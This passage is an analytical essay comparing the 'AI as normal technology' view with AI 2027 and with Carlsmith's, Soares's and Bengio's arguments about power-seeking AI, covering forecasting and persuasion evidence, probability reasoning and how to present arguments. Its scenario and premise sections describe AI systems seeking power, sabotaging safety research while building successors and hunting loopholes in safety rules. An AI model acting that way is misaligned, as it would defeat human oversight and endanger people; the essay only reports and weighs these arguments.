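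They disagree more seriously about whose use matters. Alexander's team says that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Their scenario depends mainly on AI companies, the government and the military adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are interested in the productivity of the whole economy, where hours of use matter a great deal. AI could transform research inside a few companies while hospitals and factories changed slowly. Each side would then be right about the users it focuses on, but they would still have to argue about whether the change in research could matter much without a similar change in hospitals and factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis, so they have not answered Alexander's team about one of the three groups in its scenario.

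### What "human ability" means

The third topic starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, in the original essay, that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They argue that many outcomes depend partly on chance, which nobody can predict, however clever they are. They call this unpredictable part irreducible error and think people are already close to the limit this sets in many areas. For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

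Alexander's team accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think that humans have reached that limit, or even that there is a single human level. The best forecaster in a city of a million people will beat the best in a village of a hundred, and forecasting methods improve over time. They say Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. Evolution didn't select people for forecasting as accurately as possible, so it would be odd if they had happened to reach the maximum.

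Narayanan and Kapoor found the savanna argument baffling. Their essay argues that human ability comes from knowledge and tools, including AI, and is not limited by biology, since people today are vastly more powerful than their distant ancestors but differ little from them biologically. They ask whether Alexander thinks they were suggesting that a time traveler from the savanna could predict elections. They also say that irreducible error is not a fixed number, because better polling, for instance, leads to better forecasts. They claim that computing speed is not decisive in forecasting as it is in chess, and that trained people with fairly simple tools can learn nearly all that the available data can tell them.

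So the savanna argument refutes something that Narayanan and Kapoor did not say. The history of pundits and superforecasters is more relevant because it is about methods and tools. It fits both Alexander's reading, that limits keep moving, and Narayanan and Kapoor's, that people keep improving with their tools. The two sides also disagree less about forecasting than their tone suggests. In a footnote, Alexander's team grants that the limit could be anywhere, including exactly where people are now, and objects mainly that Narayanan and Kapoor haven't given much evidence for placing it there.

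*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a definition of human ability that includes AI credits every improvement in AI to the humans who use it. If a forecasting team wins by copying a bot's answers, it would be strange to call that a human achievement. Narayanan and Kapoor's own remarks on chess suggest a test for such cases. They say that a person who plays together with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Likewise, if trained forecasters who use a bot do no better than the bot alone, then people no longer improve the forecasts.

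### The prediction and the evidence of 2026

AI forecasting has improved quickly, but its ranking depends a lot on which humans it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on a large forecasting website. That put it in the top 7% overall, but in the bottom third of the 51 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, where it also ranked 37th.

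A year later the best bots were competing with the best people. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. With only about 50 questions, luck plays a large part, and Preseen's bot had fallen to about 40th partway through the summer Cup. Alexander thinks the best people and the best bots are too close to tell apart. He also met founders who claimed large profits from betting with their systems, including one who claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. Even if these claims are true, the profits may not come from better judgment, since a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

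The other main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often call for judgment about one-off events. *AI is not normal technology* had cited an extrapolation by the same institute that put parity in mid-2027, so parity seems to have come about a year early. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would do now. It planned to collect new predictions from them in the fall of 2026.

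AI has improved more clearly at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a person or an AI system tried to change a stranger's opinion on one of ten UK policy questions. The stranger rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the questions, had been paid to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

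For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half, it only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with these limits, compared with 37 without them. In general, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones.

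The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers asked again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

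The table compares these results with the wording of the prediction.

| What the prediction says | Forecasting | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI competes with trained humans | Yes, with superforecasters and leading tournament players | Yes, with champion debaters and professional canvassers |
| Especially teams with simple tools | Partly, since ForecastBench takes the median of superforecasters' forecasts | No, each persuader wrote alone and could not paste in text |
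| The task is geopolitics, or acting against one's own interest | Partly, since elections and wars are mixed with other questions | No, the tasks were opinions and small gifts to charity |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform them | So far correct, since they are about level | Wrong for these tasks, unless AI has to write at human speed |

The prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform humans at forecasting has not been refuted so far, because AI has only matched them. Parity doesn't confirm the prediction either, since AI would have to match humans before overtaking them, and would also match them if both had reached the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

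The persuasion experiments didn't test what Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. They had raised this point in their original essay, more than a year before these results, so it wasn't a reaction to them. There they criticized an earlier evaluation, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. A £1 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call it low-stakes. *AI is not normal technology* says that both predictions are already being falsified and mentions people who died by suicide after talking to chatbots. These cases are closer to the condition about self-interest, but they don't show whether a trained human would have been less persuasive than the chatbot.

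The reasoning behind the prediction has fared worse than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that people were near the limit at persuasion and that speed is irrelevant to most tasks. But in text conversations about policy, people were not near the limit, and AI's advantage seems to have come from writing a lot quickly. They might reply that people are not worse at persuasion itself, since they tied with AI when it was held to human speed. They had said it was unclear how much their prediction should allow for minor human limitations such as impatience, and being unable to type 300 words in a second is arguably another such limitation.

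Both sides still held their general positions in the summer of 2026. Narayanan defended the framework in July, and Alexander wrote that month that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others and had found no decisive refutation. His team's 2025 reply argued against the prediction without proposing a way to settle it, but he now treats forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best humans at forecasting and then stops improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too, at least for the near future. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

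### How one result can move two people differently

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, shows how people can disagree about a result without either of them being unreasonable. In its simplest form, it says:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false)

Suppose Ann and Bill both think there is a 20% chance that within five years AI will do most of the work junior lawyers do today. Then a new AI system scores in the top tenth on the bar exam. Ann thinks the exam measures legal ability, so she would not expect such a score unless AI was getting close to doing the job. Bill thinks it mostly measures memory, which language models are good at, so he would expect a high score either way.

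| | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the result | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of the score if the claim is true | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of the score if the claim is false | 30% | 80% |
| Odds multiplied by | 3 | 1.125 |
| Belief after one result | 43% | 22% |
| Belief after five independent results of the same kind | 98% | 31% |

Ann and Bill started with the same belief, saw the same evidence and calculated correctly. After five exams, Ann is nearly certain and probably thinks Bill is in denial, while Bill thinks Ann is falling for hype. Bill would need 31 such results to reach even 90%.

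Bill's assumption is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They argue that GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the bar exam is very little evidence of whether AI can practice law. In their view, the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles real professional work. They say the only sure test is to build an application and try it out with professionals in realistic conditions. If Ann and Bill both thought that success in such a trial was four times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, both would multiply their odds by four after a success. After one exam and one successful trial, Ann would be at 75% and Bill at 53%, so the trial would move Bill but not bring the two into agreement.

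The calculation assumes that Ann and Bill mean the same thing by the claim they are judging. Alexander and his opponents sometimes meant different things by "human ability", and Bayes' rule can't correct for that.

### Whether the two worldviews can be compared

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people with different frameworks can understand each other at all. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that competing scientific theories can be incommensurable, or lacking a common measure. Their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, and they may use the same words differently. Before Copernicus, for example, astronomers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth. Kuhn thought the two sides could still communicate, and he compared the difficulty to that of translating between languages.

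Robert Fogelin argued in "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985) that people can settle a dispute by argument only if they share a background of beliefs and ways of resolving questions. In what he called a deep disagreement, people clash over this background, so they may have no rational way to settle the dispute even if they are unbiased and well informed. One of his examples was abortion, where people disagree about the moral status of the fetus.

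Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable framework makes no sense. Recognizing that somebody has beliefs at all requires being able to interpret much of what they say. People can identify a disagreement only if they agree about much else.

The milder form of Kuhn's account fits much of the exchange about AI. "Diffusion" and "human ability" are somewhat like "planet", in that the two sides draw the boundary in different places and neither noticed at first. But Davidson's objection also applies, since Narayanan and Kapoor had to understand Alexander's reading of "human ability" to complain about it, and they needed only a few paragraphs to explain the difference.

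Fogelin's account comes closest to fitting the dispute about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a serious estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Since an AI catastrophe has neither, they think estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy. Alexander's team replies that nuclear war also has neither. A quarter of the forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%, yet people still prepare for one. The team adds that in early March 2020, some people considered preparing for a COVID pandemic too speculative. In its view, people who are very uncertain shouldn't act as though they were certain they were safe.

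This is a disagreement about what counts as a good reason to act, so more data about AI will probably not end it. But both sides argue from cases that the other recognizes, such as insurance and nuclear war, and both accept that some results would count against them. Alexander has said which forecasting results would support his opponents, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had tried to make predictions that could test whether AI is behaving like normal technology. Such common ground would be rare if the disagreement were deep in Fogelin's sense.

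### Whether middle positions are inconsistent

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against blending their worldview with that of *AI 2027*. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

Some combinations of the two groups' views contradict themselves. Someone might expect AI systems to take over most important decisions within three years, and also expect organizations to try out each system on minor tasks until it has proved reliable. The second expectation comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety, which depends on having enough time for these trials, and a three-year takeover would not leave that time. Picking a date halfway between the two groups' predictions is little better without a reason to expect AI to develop at that speed.

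Other mixtures are consistent. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow diffusion, but it still expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology. These views are compatible because a slow change can still be enormous. Someone could also believe that AI research will soon speed up dramatically inside a few companies while laws and habits hold back its effects elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor have little reason to object to this, because they say their own argument would survive such a speed-up.

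Some positions don't lie between the two. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI as "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. That is compatible with either fast or slow change, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI's social effects are hard to predict. The warning about mixtures is therefore right about some of them, but it doesn't show that middle positions generally tend to be inconsistent. Whether a mixture is inconsistent depends on whether the part it borrows relies on something the rest of it denies.

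An undecided person can think there is a 30% chance that *AI 2027* is roughly right and a 70% chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are, without believing in a world that combines the two. Such a person would look for policies that make sense either way. Alexander's team calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", because both groups want transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and AI incident reporting.

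## Setting out one's own case for readers who start from other premises

Much of the exchange about diffusion and human ability went wrong because each side filled gaps in the other's text with its own assumptions. Writers can't prevent this, but they can leave fewer gaps. People who write about AI have tried numbering their premises, telling a story with specific dates, answering objections one at a time and explaining what they did not mean. Each technique makes part of the reasoning easier to see but has also caused new misunderstandings.

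### Numbered premises with probabilities

The best-known numbered argument about AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability.

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. All six premises are about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

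| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
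| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He published the numbers anyway because he thought readers would learn less about his view from a phrase like "significant risk" and have less to disagree with.

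In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about. Doubling the probability of premise 5 to 80% would be enough to account for the increase, and so would doubling that of premise 3.

The list lets a reader who rejects the conclusion say where the argument fails. Yann LeCun would probably object to premise 3, since he expects engineers to build safe objectives into their systems. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the claim that systems with many different goals would all seek power, which premises 3 and 4 rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to keep important decisions away from unproven systems, which could count against premise 4 or against the part of premise 3 about systems that look attractive to deploy.

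Readers can also use the numbers to see how much each disagreement matters. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. He said he was more optimistic about possible remedies, but that the difference was tiny compared with how uncertain they both were.

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, was much further away. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) uses a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. The last column of this table shows what Carlsmith's total would be if he replaced only that row's number with Soares's.

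| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Deployed unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | 5% | 77% | |

The third premise matters most. Carlsmith expects early failures to frighten people into action, as the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did. Soares points to COVID-19, which cost $10 trillion and still has not led the world to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith then describes a rogue AI that kills 50 million people before anyone can stop it, and says the backlash would be enormous. Soares agrees that this might be enough, but doesn't expect it to happen, because he thinks few systems would be capable of doing that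 much damage without also being capable of killing everyone. They now disagree about how large the gap is between those two levels of capability, which is a much narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity.

People can work from the same list of premises and still be discussing different things. Soares says he set aside Carlsmith's definition of an APS system and used his own idea of a dangerous system, so some of the gap between him and Carlsmith may come from their definitions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's premises, because the two sets are close but not identical. One of its claims, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, is not among his six premises.

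The list also does not cover the objection that other problems should come first. Carlsmith says he is not comparing work on this risk with work on anything else.

### Whether splitting a claim lowers its probability

Soares's main criticism is that the method tends to produce low numbers. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. With n steps, the product is then near (1/2)ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps. Critics call this mistake the multi-stage fallacy. Soares's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about a 2% chance.

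The multiplication itself is correct, since the probability that two claims are both true always equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The second probability is hard to judge because people have to imagine a world in which the first claim is true. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, for instance, then something has gone badly wrong with both engineering and government, and the chance of worse to come should be higher than it seems today. People who don't adjust enough for this will give the later premises probabilities that are too low.

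Soares shows that survival can be split up in the same way. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent and safety-minded. A cautious person might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith had included a positive version of his argument, which gave a 95% chance of survival, but in that version any one of several lucky breaks is enough to save humanity. Soares thought it couldn't correct the bias, because adding more lucky breaks to such a list raises the chance of survival.

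Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and splitting the claim into parts shows why. He thinks a good list has as many steps as the claim needs. In his view, catastrophe needs nearly all of his premises, whereas survival does not need all of Soares's conditions, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years or with a mediocre research culture. He also suggests that any underlying fact that would make several premises true should itself be a premise.

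This answers the example about survival better than the general criticism. The number of steps can matter even to someone watching for the problem. Soares got 69% on the six-premise version and 77% on the shorter one. Carlsmith got about 5% on both, but he had tried to make his figures consistent, so this was not an independent check. He had also warned in the report that a short list can hide how many things have to go wrong.

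Readers can test their own estimates by breaking both catastrophe and survival into parts. Someone who finds Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and Soares's 22.5% for survival equally sensible still has to account for the remaining 72.5%.

### Saying what supports each claim

When a writer gives a probability, readers learn how confident the writer is but not why. Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, addressed this in his 2017 guide *Reasoning Transparency*. He advises writers to open with a summary of their main conclusions, to say which considerations matter most to them, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. Without this, writers can sound equally confident whether they have studied the evidence closely, skimmed a paper, asked an expert or simply have a hunch.

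Carlsmith's report does much of this. He says his 65% for premise 1 comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not discuss, and invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives 95% to premise 6 but says he hasn't thought about it very much. A reader checking the argument therefore knows that most of the reasoning is in premises 2 to 5. He also admits two general reasons for doubt, that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he talks to about AI are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

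Such admissions help readers decide how much to trust an argument, but people who repeat the argument usually leave them out. The 5% figure fits into a headline or a conversation more easily than the range from 1% to 40% or the remark about friends. The guidance also can't settle which kinds of support should count. Narayanan and Kapoor would learn from Carlsmith's explanation that premise 1 rests on a subjective forecast, which for them is a reason to set the number aside.

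### A dated scenario

A list of premises gives readers little idea of what the world would look like if those premises were true. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives this as a reason for writing the scenario. Many people had said that AI might take over, but few had worked through how it would happen. He hoped readers could point to an event in the scenario and say whether they expected it. He also thought a story would feel more real than an abstract argument and that more people would finish it.

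Writing the story also exposed problems to its authors. They tried for some time to write a good ending in which humanity had more than a few months to solve alignment, but every version required governments to behave in ways the authors found unrealistic. The published "slowdown" ending therefore depends on a short pause and a lot of luck.

Authors using this format have to choose details they consider unlikely. For example, the team had to give its AI systems particular goals, and Lifland recalls thinking the ones they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. In the "race" ending, the systems kill nearly everyone, but Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill all humans below 50%. A reader who sees only the story can't tell these guesses from the parts the team was confident about.

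Choosing the most likely event at every step would not solve the problem. Lifland imagines an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The resulting story would describe a future in which surprisingly little happens. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, though he knows that each one would have given critics something to mock.

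### Why readers saw a prediction of 2027

The authors tried to signal their doubts. In the launch post, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they were "highly uncertain, of course", and Scott Alexander subtitled Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario's title contained a year, and in the opening lines, which a blog reprinted as *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), the authors called it "our best guess". Lifland told Filan that readers focused on dates more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

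The explanation is partly practical. When the team began writing in early 2024, the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and rewriting the story around a later year would have taken a lot of work.

The rest is statistical, because the median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, can fall well after the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later decades. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2030. Adding more distant possibilities moves the median later without changing the most likely year.

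Subtracting one median date from another can also mislead readers. Lifland's median for an AI that fully automates coding was 2032 and his median for AGI was 2035, but his median for the gap between them was only about 1.25 years, not three. Both the time until the first milestone and the gap after it have a small chance of being very long, and the median of the sum of two such quantities is usually greater than the sum of their medians.

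In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the authors' organization, published a post on how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". An interview Lifland seems to have recorded shortly afterwards suggests how hard such corrections are. The team had first displayed a forecast on its website using Lifland's figures and labeled it as his. Journalists attributed it to Kokotajlo anyway because he was better known, so the team displayed Kokotajlo's instead.

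### How the scenario scored

Dates are useful because people can check them. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. They estimated that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and that most of the events they had described were on schedule.

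| What they predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding skill, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months for the top company | 0 to 2 months among the top US companies |
| AI agents that impress people but are unreliable and not widely used | Broadly correct |

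In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence ran from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and with that included, its model put the jump between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends partly on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, but the authors preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew slightly faster than their model had implied, but at only 66% of the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. They had also revised their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so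 part of the shortfall on that measure comes from the changed starting point. The authors were grading their own work, though they disclose all of this and a reader can redo the calculations from their spreadsheet.

The easiest predictions in a scenario are also the first that can be graded. The authors admit that their description of how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. The claims that divide people most, about whether AI systems will secretly pursue their own goals, come later in the story and may be hard to grade even then. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a similar point, calling "aligned" "a claim, not a measurement".

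Even perfect forecasts of benchmark results might not bring the two sides together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same test results and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Responses to Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), support this. Astral Codex Ten says he got nearly everything right, though the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't appear. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded. One side sees the scenario as evidence of its author's foresight, while the other sees it as evidence that a person can predict the technology correctly and still not know what it will do to society.

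A dated scenario at least lets critics respond with dated predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* argues that the scenario is far off and makes predictions against it, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, found faults in the team's forecasting model, and the team corrected some of them. But Lifland was disappointed by how few people wrote good alternative scenarios. It may be part of the reason that many critics, like the normal-technology authors, don't think such scenarios are worth writing.

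### Answering objections one by one

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, replied to 13 objections to his own view. Each has a heading such as "For those who think that AGI and ASI will be kind to us" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), so a doubtful reader can go straight to the relevant reply.

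The format works well when readers object because they are missing a step in the argument. Under one heading, Bengio answers people who think that companies will build only well-behaved systems and that existing laws are enough. He asks the reader to imagine an AI with a goal and a set of safety rules written in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the goal is easy to reach under every reading of the rules, but if it is hard to reach, the system will search for a reading that allows it, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes. Governments can patch a law after a company has exploited it, but they may not get many chances to patch the rules for a system smarter than any legal team. A reader who disagrees can still see why the existence of rules doesn't reassure Bengio.

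Bengio also replies to the complaint that worrying about AI is like Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on a tiny probability. He answers that the probability isn't tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He concedes that current systems reason and plan less well than people, that treaties on software are difficult to verify, and that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk.

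The people who hold these objections might not accept Bengio's wording. He attributes none of the 13 to a named person, so readers can't compare his version with the original. His last heading, about the lack of reliable quantifiable predictions, is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote. No heading covers their central argument, that limits outside the technology will slow its effects however capable it becomes. Bengio wrote nine months before their essay, but the omission shows that a list of objections can look complete to its author when it isn't.

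LeCun, whom Bengio calls a friend and has often debated, might recognize only part of his own position in Bengio's account. Bengio answers the argument that good AI systems will defeat bad ones, but in his version they win because there are more good people than bad. In his interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun relied instead on the number of developers and the record of past countermeasures. Bengio's strongest reply applies to both versions: attackers may have the advantage, for example with a biological weapon that spreads before anyone has a cure. His other reply, that a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI, applies mainly to his own version.

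People with the present-harms view have more to complain about. Bengio writes that others have asked him to stop discussing catastrophe because it distracts from existing harms. He replies that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child laborers, and that both groups should unite behind regulation. He says he would understand the request if there were a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. But their complaint is about which problems should come first, and they can make it even if catastrophe is possible.

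That condition reflects an assumption behind the whole essay. Bengio thinks the stakes are so high that people need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. Marc Andreessen puts the burden of proof on people who predict disaster. A reader who agrees with Andreessen can read all 13 replies and conclude that Bengio has shown only that catastrophe is possible. People who take AI safety seriously but consider extinction unlikely may also be put off by the essay's title and by Bengio's remark that many of the arguments he has heard are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning.

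Answering objections separately can also miss how doubts combine. Carlsmith explained to Soares that his estimate of the risk was so much lower because he saw a substantial chance that many claims Soares put above 90% were false. He didn't name any decisive objection. Someone with many such doubts could agree with Bengio that no single objection justifies ignoring the risk and still put the risk at 5%.

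Bengio's earlier essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, is a dialogue with an imaginary person who sees no need to worry. The format lets the doubter ask follow-up questions, but Bengio wrote both parts.

### Saying what a thesis does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor had the opposite problem, because readers kept agreeing with them for reasons they did not hold. Their guide came out in September 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Many people found the new model disappointing, and interest in the normal-technology essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them.

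They blame the word "normal" for some of the confusion. They say it does not mean that AI is trivial, that people can relax, or that AI's effects are predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody foresaw. Chatbots, they say, have already surprised most observers with AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis", while the widely predicted manipulation of elections hasn't happened. Nor are they sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The title has no "a" before "normal" because their argument covers everything that people call AI, not just one kind. In an ideal world they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but it wouldn't have made clear that they were arguing against treating AI as an exception.

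They then reduce the essay to a claim about causes, which they say is all a person has to accept to share their view. Put as a numbered list, it goes roughly like this:

1. A long chain of causes connects an improvement in AI's abilities to an effect on society.
2. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.
3. People and institutions therefore have many opportunities to shape the effects, and should concentrate on deployment more than on the speed of development.
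4. This would remain true if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power are, and should be, outside the system.

The restatement makes it much easier to see which evidence matters. The launch of a single model has little bearing on any of the four claims, but a case of serious harm before deployment would count against the second.

It also makes the thesis sound less controversial than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a very weak claim, but the *AI 2027* team would reject at least two parts of it. In the scenario, the crucial failure happens inside the company, where AI systems appear to be sabotaging safety research while they help build their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor could count this internal use as deployment. The second claim would then hold, but deployment would begin long before any customer or regulator saw the system, and people outside the company would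 have far fewer opportunities to intervene.

The fourth claim raises a different difficulty, because the words "are, and should be" combine a prediction with a recommendation. If a company gives an AI system broad powers, that counts against the prediction that limits will hold, but gives the authors more reason to recommend limits. They say openly that their framework is as much a prescription as a prediction. A reader who wants to test it has to separate the two, which the restatement doesn't do.

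Nobody seems to have measured whether the guide corrected the misreadings. A disclaimer only reaches people who read past the title. The title words "Normal" and "2027" each helped make a long text famous, but also gave people who never opened it a wrong idea of its contents.

### Fitting a text to its readers

There is some early evidence on which kinds of text appeal to AI researchers. In 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 of them about the future of AI and the arguments for risk. Later that year Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to rate each of eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

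They preferred technical material that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues. Their top choice was "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argues that larger models can behave in qualitatively new ways. A talk by Gates about what researchers had said in the interviews came second, and a talk by Carlsmith, based on his report about power-seeking AI, came last.

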